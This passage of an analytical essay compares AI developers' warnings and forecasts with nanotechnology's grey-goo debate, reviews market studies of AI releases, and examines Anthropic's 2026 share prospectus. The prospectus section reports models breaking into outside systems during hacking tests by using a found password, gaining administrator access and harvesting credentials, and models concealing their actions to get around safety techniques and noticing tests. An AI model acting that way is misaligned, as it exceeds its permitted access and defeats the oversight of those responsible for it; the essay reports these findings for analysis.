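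This way of counting can make almost any market look enormous. If a $30,000 car has a scratch-resistant coating that contains $30 worth of nanoparticles, the forecast's method adds the full $30,000 to the nanotechnology market. In 2004 the consultancy Lux Research used a similar method to project sales of $2.6 trillion by 2014, of which nanomaterials made up only about $13 billion, or 0.5 percent. In 2007 Michael Berger, editor of the website Nanowerk, criticized such figures as hype for this reason.

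Predictions about electronics were even more likely to come true. Officials defined nanotechnology by size, as work with structures smaller than about 100 nanometres. The chip industry's published roadmap already projected that features on ordinary chips would shrink below that limit by about 2005. Much of the industry would then count as nanotechnology without changing its plans.

By this generous count, the forecast came true early. Lux put worldwide revenue from "nano-enabled" products at $731 billion in 2012 and above $1 trillion in 2013. Hardly anyone noticed, because most of the money went to products that people would have bought anyway. The forecast was precise, dated and apparently correct, but it was a poor guide to how much difference nanotechnology would make. Anyone forecasting an AI market can inflate the figure in the same way, by counting the full price of every product that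 contains AI instead of the price of the AI alone.

The forecast helped raise public money, though it could not have started the funding. Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme to coordinate and increase federal research, in January 2000, before the workshop met. But supporters of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act quoted the trillion-dollar figure in Congress. The act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, authorised $3.7 billion over four years. Competition between countries also increased funding. Audétat writes that European officials did not know how to react to the American programme except by funding nanotechnology themselves to stay competitive.

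### Grey goo

Nanotechnology's most radical promise and its most radical fear both came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. Assemblers could make almost anything cheaply, including more assemblers. Drexler warned that if some escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might keep copying themselves until they had consumed every living thing. He called this the "gray goo" problem.

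The fear rests on repeated doubling. If a machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, the figure Drexler used, there would be two machines after about 17 minutes, four after 33, and about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. The arithmetic is sound, and bacteria can multiply this way, but it is doubtful whether anyone could build a machine that copies itself so quickly from whatever material it finds.

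For years few people outside the field paid attention. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves and small groups could use the technologies, and he proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research. Joy had nothing to sell in nanotechnology, so the essay was hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) then depicted a swarm of murderous nanorobots, and in 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was also worried about nanotechnology.

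This publicity came at a bad time for researchers who were asking governments for money. Many European shoppers had recently rejected genetically modified food, and officials feared that the public would reject nanotechnology too. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, became the leading critic of assemblers. He was also a prominent supporter of the federal programme and had founded a company to make carbon nanotubes.

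Smalley made two technical objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. To place one atom exactly, an assembler would also have to control all the neighbouring atoms, and the many tiny "fingers" needed to do this would not fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins to order in living cells, show that machines of this general kind are possible. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and make only biological materials, so a machine that depended on them could not build a steel beam or a computer chip.

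*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the final exchange between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Bush signed the nanotechnology act two days later. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term for building with assemblers. The final act replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, a process chemists already knew how to carry out.

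The sociologist Cynthia Selin described this struggle in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007). Drexler's vision had helped make the word "nanotechnology" exciting. As money arrived, scientists and officials redefined the word to mean nearer-term products: new materials, coatings and smaller chips. The new meaning excluded assemblers, without which there could be no grey goo. Scientists and officials could not easily have kept Drexler's promise while dropping the fear of grey goo, since both depended on machines that copy themselves.

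Nanotechnology's promoters kept making extravagant claims, however. In 2002 Roco and Bainbridge edited another report, on combining nanotechnology with biology, computing and brain science to improve human abilities. Audétat recalls that it discussed connecting brains with machines and with other brains, and says such speculation often had no connection to what laboratories were doing. The promoters seem to have objected less to extravagant ideas than to ideas that might frighten people.

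The scientists who dismissed the danger of assemblers may still have been right, since nobody has built one in the 40 years since Drexler's book. But the evidence did not settle the matter in 2003, and the official study that followed, published by the US National Research Council in 2006, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might eventually do. Drexler himself argued in 2004, with Chris Phoenix, that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators, which would make an accident very unlikely. Scientists could have studied the danger before dismissing it, but they mostly did not.

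The less spectacular fear that nanoparticles might be toxic got much more attention. Very small particles can enter the lungs and cells more easily than large ones, and they react more readily because more of their material is on the surface. In 2004 the toxicologist Eva Oberdörster reported signs of damage in the brains of young fish exposed to Smalley's carbon molecules in water. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected long carbon nanotubes into mice and saw the kind of inflammation that asbestos causes. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had already recommended in 2004 that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, but they saw no sign that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future.

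US spending on health and environmental safety rose from about $38 million in 2006, around 3 percent of the federal nanotechnology budget, to roughly $90 million in 2010, or nearly 5 percent. Critics thought this far too little, but it was a substantial sum for studying a fear that might have hurt sales. Toxicity was easier to study and act on than grey goo, because a laboratory could test existing particles within months and the results could help make a product safer without abandoning it.

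Nanotechnology also delivered some of its medical promises late and by an unexpected route. Many researchers hoped that nanoparticles carrying cancer drugs would leak out of the faulty blood vessels around tumours and collect in the tumours. According to the science blog Trial and Error, more than a third of nanomedicine's projected value depended on this effect, known as EPR. The effect turned out to be weak in people, and Wilhelm and colleagues found in 2016 that even in animals only 0.7 percent of a typical dose reached the tumour. Four years later, nanoparticles made of fat carried the genetic material in the main mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which billions of people have received.

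### The comparison with AI

In nanotechnology, warnings of catastrophe came from a visionary on the edge of the field, a computer scientist from outside it, campaigners and a novelist. The people with money at stake tried to quieten them. If talk of danger reliably sold technology, Smalley and Roco should have welcomed the grey goo scenario as proof of how powerful nanotechnology would be. Their opposition counts against the general claim that fear sells, and it makes AI developers' warnings more surprising. It doesn't show that those warnings are sincere, because AI developers mostly need to persuade investors, whereas nanotechnology's promoters needed to persuade politicians, who worry about frightened voters.

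Scientists have also warned about their own work before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists, including Paul Berg, asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied until the next year, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced safety rules. Many of the scientists later decided that they had overestimated the danger. They had almost no products to advertise, so the episode shows that insiders can sincerely raise an alarm and still be wrong. Collins told his audience in 1999 that the Human Genome Project set aside 5 percent of its research budget to study ethical, legal and social problems, but these were milder, concerning privacy and discrimination rather than extinction.

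Governments paid for most of the early work in nanotechnology and for the public genome project, and they could attach conditions, such as studies of ethics or toxicity. Private companies and their investors, who are paying for most of the development of the largest AI models, have less reason to fund research that might slow sales unless a law or a worried customer demands it. Like Icelanders in 1999, AI investors in 2026 are paying for results that may be years away, but they can examine much more than a press release.

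AI developers already sell products that people use heavily, whereas deCODE had no medicine on the market and early nanotechnology offered mostly sunscreen, stain-resistant trousers and better tennis balls. But businesses have only begun to adopt the newest AI products. Gartner (2026) reports that 17 percent of organisations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60 percent expect to do so within two years, a forecast that can be checked in 2028. It also expects companies to cancel over 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

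Claims about AI capabilities can often be tested much sooner. Collins's prediction about a patient could not be tested for 11 years, but Altman's research intern was due 11 months after he promised it. A developer that repeatedly misses such dates will lose credibility while the same people are still in charge. Claims about catastrophe are harder to check, as they were for grey goo, because only the catastrophe itself would fully test them. But AI agents have already broken into outside networks, whereas nobody ever saw a primitive assembler escape from a laboratory. Researchers can therefore study smaller losses of control in existing AI systems, which gives this fear some of the advantage that the fear of toxicity had.

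Genomics also suggests distinguishing between kinds of capability claims. A forecast that AI will write most of a company's code resembles the schedule for sequencing the genome, because the company controls the budget, the staff and the task. Amodei's forecast that AI will greatly speed up biology is closer to the story of John. AI may find drug targets far faster than the researchers who studied those French families, but getting from their gene to an approved drug took 12 years, much of it spent testing the drug in people.

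## Do the statements move money?

A venture capital fund that buys part of a young company usually profits by selling its stake later, to another investor or on the stock market. Its partners therefore have to guess both how good the technology is and what other investors will think of it. In a 2023 article, Kean Birch, who studies technology and finance at York University in Toronto, described *reflexive expectations*, in which investors back a story partly because they expect other investors to back it.

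Suppose a fund can buy into an AI company at a valuation of $10 billion. Its partners think the technology has a 10 percent chance of working. If it works, the company will be worth $50 billion, and if it doesn't, the company will be worth nothing. The expected value is $5 billion, so they shouldn't invest if they plan to hold their stake. But they also see a 70 percent chance that other funds will buy in at a $20 billion valuation next year. If they plan to sell then, the company is worth $14 billion to them, even if they get nothing when no buyers appear, so they invest. A confident forecast from the chief executive can raise that 70 percent chance without changing anyone's opinion of the technology.

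Private funding is especially open to this. On the stock market, sceptics can bet against a company by borrowing its shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. They can rarely do that with a private company, so the most enthusiastic investors set the price. Their money also pays for chips and engineers, which may raise the 10 percent too.

Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion in its last private round, in May 2026, and about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. Investors who bought in May because they expected others to pay more were right, but so were those who bought because the company's sales were growing very fast.

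### Software shares in February 2026

Stock prices change all day, so they are easier to study than funding rounds. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares for most of 2026, so nearly all the evidence concerns other companies, often ones that AI might put out of business.

At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, a tool that lets office workers hand tasks to its Claude model. The plug-ins adapted the tool to industries such as law and finance. Over the next few days, investors sold shares in companies that make business software, legal databases and financial data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, adds that FactSet, a financial data company, fell 10 percent after Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February.

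Software companies were already in trouble. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that an index of North American software shares was down more than 20 percent for the year by 6 February, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was flat. The software index fell about 15 percent in January, almost all of it before the plug-ins came out, and then 6 percent or a little more in the first week of February. Software companies had been growing more slowly since the pandemic, and many charge per employee, so they lose revenue when customers lay people off. They had also been giving staff so many shares that some private buyers no longer wanted to buy the companies.

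Anthropic had presented the plug-ins as a fairly minor update, so its boasts can't explain why investors reacted so strongly. Shareholders were selling because they expected corporations to replace their big software suppliers with programs they wrote themselves using AI, and they seem to have formed that expectation mostly on their own. Several analysts called the reaction overblown, and Paul Wick, an investment manager whom Struta interviewed, saw no real sign that corporations were making this switch.

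Later that month Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks still depend on. Shares in IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of this code, fell about 13 percent on 23 February.

### What event studies have found

An event study measures whether a share did better or worse than usual around an announcement. Researchers use data from earlier months to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, and use that to predict its return on each day around the announcement. They subtract the predicted return from the actual return and add up the differences over those days. The total is called the cumulative abnormal return.

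Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, did this for the COBOL news with 31 companies. Eight of them, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or replacing old computer systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems, and seven are software companies used as the benchmark. From 23 to 25 February, the eight service companies lost 6.4 percent relative to the benchmark. They lost only 0.9 percent over the 24th and 25th, so most of the fall came on the 23rd, the day CNBC covered the story.

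The banks and other users of old systems lost 2.6 percent, though cheaper modernisation ought to help them. Alarm may have spread beyond the companies that stood to lose business, or other news may have been hurting financial shares. Gong calls the study exploratory. Shares in similar companies tend to rise and fall together, so eight of them over the same three days provide little more evidence than one would.

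Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, had far more data. They measured weekly growth in AI use through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. They then estimated each listed American company's "AI beta", which is how closely its shares had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks. They compared the fifth of companies with the highest betas to the fifth with the lowest around the dates of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and 36 by other developers.

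In the days after a release by one of the five leading developers, the high-beta shares beat the low-beta shares by 1.7 percent. Adjusting for standard influences such as company size and recent price trends reduced the gap to 0.9 percent. The evidence for this smaller gap is weak, because a gap that large would occur by chance 5 to 10 percent of the time even if releases had no effect.

The gap reached about 3.5 percent between five trading days before a leading release and ten days after, compared with about 2 percent for other developers' releases. Some of it opened before the release, which leaks could explain. But high-beta shares also did better in weeks without a leading release, by 0.34 percent a week, so the gap would have grown by about 1 percent over any period of that length. Their average weekly advantage over the whole sample was 0.60 percent, so more than half of it remains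 when the weeks with leading releases are left out. Investors apparently change their minds about AI all the time, not only when a developer announces something.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 (released in January 2025) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026), allow a closer comparison. Both came close to the best Western models of their day, but Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that their developers made different claims about cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for a similar OpenAI model, and put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Moonshot charged $15, but Kimi K3 is wordy, so a standard set of tests cost only 29 percent less to run on it than on OpenAI's best model.

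| Price change | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese developer) | not yet listed | −17.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies suffered. R1 was a sign that developers might need far fewer chips, which was bad for Nvidia. Kimi K3 was one more good model at the usual price, which was worst for smaller developers selling something similar. Taboga warns that companies were also reporting their earnings in both periods, and that in July 2026 investors were already revaluing chipmakers while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The figures therefore include the effects of a lot of other news.

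DeepSeek's cost claims rested mostly on its own figures, which later analyses called into doubt. Demand for AI chips did not fall in the following 18 months. A claim can thus cut Nvidia's market value by 17 percent even if investors draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Bonds and the end of the world

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors believe warnings of extinction, because extinction would make every investment worthless. Interest rates should be a better guide, because people who expect AI to kill everyone soon, or to make everyone rich, have less reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract their money.

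In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for this effect around the releases of leading models and found the opposite. Björkegren (2026) summarises their estimates in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reporting that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together left the yield on long-term US government bonds 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. This is a very large difference, since the average yield was about 4.25 percent. According to Andrews and Farboodi's economic model, investors had either lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" by 3 percentage points in total or come to expect slower growth. Over the same period, forecasters were moving their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

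Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases, almost half of them open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models, measured from 15 trading days before to 15 after. They rose by about the same amount around open models, and the effect across all 47 releases was close to zero. A model's quality made no clear difference, which would be surprising if investors were responding to what AI could do.

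These 47 periods of 31 trading days fall within about 700 trading days, so the average day belongs to about two of them. Björkegren's method allows for the overlap, but it cannot rule out that developers tend to release open and closed models at different points in the economic cycle. At most, the bond studies give no sign that investors came to expect doom as models improved, and they end in 2025, before the loudest warnings.

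### Separating the words from the product

When a developer releases a model, customers can use it, experts can test it, and everyone hears claims about what it means. Any of the three could move a share price, and none of these studies measures the effect of the claims alone.

Chip shares fell only between 24 and 27 January 2025, although R1 had been available since the 20th. The model had not changed in the meantime, but more people had downloaded it, outside analysts had written about it, and more investors had heard that it was cheap. This makes the cost claim a likely cause of the fall, though outsiders' evidence helped to spread it.

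Gong includes one event without a product release, Anthropic's report on AI and the labour market, published on 5 March 2026. Around that date, the companies that maintain old computer systems barely moved against the benchmark, while the banks, insurers and payment companies lost 3.1 percent. Gong suggests that investors had begun to consider the difficulty of reorganising work around AI. But the report contained data on how people use Claude, so it was more than a statement. The benchmark also consisted of software companies, so anything that hurt financial companies in particular would look like a response to the report, possibly including the war with Iran, which was in its first week.

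The Mythos model provides a cleaner case, though nobody seems to have studied it properly. In late March 2026, Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left where outsiders could find it. The draft described a model with unusual hacking abilities and warned of the danger they posed. The next day, shares in cybersecurity companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by several percent. Almost no investor could have tried the model, so they were responding to the description, whether or not it was accurate. But the draft made claims about both capability and risk, and one day's prices cannot show which claim mattered.

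Statements can move prices without a product, as the Clinton–Blair statement did to biotechnology shares in 2000. To measure how much developers' statements do so, researchers could collect every essay, speech and interview in which a chief executive made a large claim in a week when the company released nothing. They could then compare the price movements that followed with those after releases that came with little publicity. They would also need to separate promises from warnings. The essays and speeches are public and dated, so such a study would not be difficult.

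### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's *initial public offering*, its first sale of shares to the public, shows how investors treated a company known for its warnings once they could buy its shares. The offering took place in November 2026, two months after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*).

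Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but offered 980 million at $83. Its banks then used their right to buy another 147 million. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering raised a record $93.5 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale.

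The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026)). Anyone who bought at the opening price, perhaps expecting others to pay still more, had lost 13 percent by the close. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, puts the company's market value that evening at $1.75 trillion. Unusually for a chief executive addressing new shareholders, Amodei told CNBC that day that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose to go at 90 while it worked out how to do so safely.

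Risk claims evidently did not deter investors enough to prevent the largest share offering in history, but it is harder to say whether they attracted any. Strong demand is what we would expect if warnings attract investors, who may take them as a sign that the technology is powerful. But Anthropic's revenue growth would explain the demand just as well, since a company growing this fast would attract investors even if its chief executive never mentioned danger. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.2 billion, so the third quarter alone brought in about $17 billion, more than the previous two quarters together.

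Investors might also believe the warnings and buy shares anyway. Government bonds offer no protection to someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, since they would be worthless too if it did. Her choice of investments should therefore depend only on the futures where people survive, and in many of those Anthropic does well. Dangers that fall mainly on the company, such as lawsuits or a model it cannot safely release, are a better reason to pay less for its shares.

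The price has since swung widely. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, below the offer price (Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause, although the Axios report on employees' fears about unreleased models, the kind of news that should worry shareholders, came out the same day. Newly listed shares often swing without a clear cause. By 4 December the price was back at $91.88, after rising 11 percent in a single day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026)). Now that the shares trade daily, researchers can test whether Anthropic's own warnings raise or lower the price.

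### Contracts for computing power

Much of the money that developers raise goes on computing power, which they order years ahead. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a reported $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $38 billion from Amazon, on top of its $250 billion order from Microsoft. The three orders came to about 45 times its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion with Microsoft.

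These contracts are a very large example of van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. A developer can freely revise a forecast that AI will need vast amounts of computing, but once it has signed a contract, it has to pay or renegotiate. Its suppliers take on obligations too. Oracle, for example, borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres, and its lenders expect repayment however good the models turn out to be.

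Some suppliers also invest in their customers. When Anthropic made its promise to Microsoft, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them. Both were also among the seven companies that bought shares privately in November 2026, along with Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Part of that $26 billion will probably return to them as orders for chips and cloud services. These suppliers know the technology well, so their investment is some evidence that it is valuable. But they would also have reason to invest if they only wanted to keep a large customer buying.

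A developer with large computing contracts has to find new revenue or new investors even if its forecasts were wrong, which gives it a strong reason to keep expectations high. The contracts also make acting on a warning more expensive, because a developer that pauses training still has to pay for the computers unless it can use them for something else.

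## What companies tell investors under legal liability

For years Anthropic could warn about extinction with few consequences for itself. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that these warnings helped set the company apart from its competitors, whereas the warnings in a share prospectus are legal statements to people deciding whether to buy. That is some reason to trust the prospectus more than the company's essays, but legal liability also gives a company reason to list dangers that its managers consider far-fetched.

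### The rules for a share offering

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is the *prospectus*, which describes the business and its risks. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents, and Anthropic had to say so on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The threat of lawsuits is the main thing that keeps companies honest.

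Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement was false about something important to investors, or left out a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, the directors and the banks that sold the shares. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company has almost no defence. Buyers can recover at most the offer price. If Anthropic's shares became worthless because of something it had hidden, they could in theory claim back all $93.5 billion.

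Under the SEC's general rule against fraud, investors can sue over public statements, including essays, that misled them about a company's shares. But they have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it cost them money. This would be very hard to prove for an essay about the future of civilisation.

A 1995 US law usually protects forward-looking statements by a company whose shares already trade, if the company labels them and adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, though judges can still apply an older doctrine under which a forecast isn't misleading if specific warnings accompany it. A company going public therefore has to be more careful about what it promises, and has more reason to warn investors about risks.

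Courts also disregard *puffery*, praise so vague that no sensible investor would rely on it. Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization" in their letter to shareholders, and a court would probably treat that as puffery. Opinions are riskier, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold, or for leaving out facts that undercut it. Anthropic writes that it believes the market will reward trustworthy AI. Investors can't sue just because this turns out to be wrong, but they might if they could show that Anthropic's managers never believed it.

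### Why lawyers add risks

Investors can't easily complain that a company hid a danger it listed, so its lawyers list nearly everything they can think of. Adding a paragraph takes them little time, but it can lower the price if it frightens buyers. In an offering as large as Anthropic's, a 1 percent drop would have cost more than $900 million. But investors had already been reading about extinction for weeks when Anthropic published its prospectus, so repeating the warning probably had very little effect on the price.

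The lawyers were presumably thinking of a disaster short of human extinction, after which shareholders could still sue. If the prospectus were more optimistic than Amodei's speeches, shareholders could quote the speeches against Anthropic. His public warnings therefore gave the company a reason to put similar ones in the prospectus, whether or not the people who signed it believed them, so the prospectus does not independently confirm the essays.

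Research on whether investors learn anything from these lists has mostly used annual reports, which the SEC has required to include a risk section since 2005. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues counted words related to risk in reports from the first few years of the requirement. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it. When a company wrote more than its circumstances would predict, investors treated its shares as riskier and the price tended to fall, so they did learn something from the sections.

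Later work is less encouraging. Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang found in 2019 that investors reacted less to such disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in 2016 that investors reacted more strongly when companies described their risks specifically, with names, places and numbers. Both studies covered companies whose shares were already trading, so they are only indirect evidence about a first prospectus. Still, they are some reason to pay more attention to specific facts than to length.

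### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words. The equivalent sections were 50,400 words for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum is the fairer comparison because Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, when filings were generally shorter. Quantinuum's section was almost three-quarters as long as Anthropic's, although quantum computing is not generally seen as a threat to human survival.

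In the most quoted passage of its S-1, Anthropic warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says the danger is greatest if people misuse such systems, turn them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges this concern even "within our organization". Omitting the internal concern would have been legally risky after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's public estimate, so including it is only weak evidence of candour.

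In its prospectus, Anthropic often describes a danger to the public and then explains how it could hurt the company, because a prospectus is supposed to tell investors what could happen to their money. It warns, for example, that inadequate safety measures could lead to accidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

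Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. One model found a password and used it to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

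Liability makes this kind of disclosure hard to avoid, because a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Facebook on this ground. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, according to the shareholders, it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic's account of the break-ins is better evidence than its general warnings because it describes past events and the company could be sued for getting them wrong. The company's finding about the models' goals is harder for outsiders to check.

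Anthropic also warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. One reason it gives is that the models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could damage the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing what they are doing, which may make it harder to measure how well they follow their developers' intentions. They may also notice that they are being tested, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in the version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

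These are unusual things to tell customers of a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors. They are also specific enough for an investor to ask about them and later check the answers.

### AI that improves AI

Anthropic's prospectus presents recursive self-improvement as both a danger and a plan. The company warns that AI which contributes to its own development could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors who buy shares because of this plan will expect managers to carry it out, much as funders do in van Lente's promise-requirement cycle.

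Anthropic made a more definite claim a week later, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. It added that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. That definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explains that meeting the definition would trigger extra precautions. The claim warns investors about an obligation, but it could also excite them. It is also one of the few capability claims that Anthropic has made under strict liability, though the word "may" commits the company to little.

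The amendment also discloses contracts that would make a slowdown expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mills adds that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand.

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first" (reproduced in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The prospectus supports both parts of the accusation. It does not show that the warning is insincere, because a frightened developer following Alexander's plan C would also want to build such AI first.

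### The prospectus beside the essays

Anthropic's leaders and staff have spoken about the same matters elsewhere, usually with more numbers and dates.

| Subject | In the prospectus | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Amodei has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and Hubinger more than 10 percent for extinction within ten years |
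| Loss of control | Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet |
| Making AI safe | Safety measures may not keep up with capability | Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe |
| Pace | Frequent new models are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" | Amodei called in September for developers to coordinate on slowing down |

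In a 2023 interview, Amodei gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through people misusing AI. Nolan describes this as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's description covers more than extinction, so his estimate is not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

The lack of a figure in the prospectus's warning about extinction doesn't show that the company privately thinks the risk is lower. An executive can offer a rough guess in an interview, but shareholders may ask how the company calculated a percentage in a prospectus, so a cautious lawyer would delete the number even if everyone involved believed it.

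Executives also aren't always more alarming outside the prospectus. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to what Coxon had meant by his criticism, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is the username of Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks Anthropic should be much more alarmed and chose this clip to make that point. But a chance of 10 to 25 percent would be very high for a catastrophe of this size, so Amodei seems to adjust his emphasis to his audience.

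Anthropic also disclosed more about its safety spending elsewhere than in the version of the prospectus that Reuters saw. In that version it called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear, but did not disclose the cost. Earlier in September it had said publicly that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. A single week may not be typical, but an investor can learn more about the company's priorities from that figure than from further warnings.

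Anthropic's prospectus and its conduct both indicate that Amodei's essay was not a promise that the company would slow development by itself. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after he published his call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz interprets the company's position as accepting outside evaluators on its own, but slowing down only if the whole industry does. This does not contradict Amodei, who had asked for coordination.

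### Candid or played down

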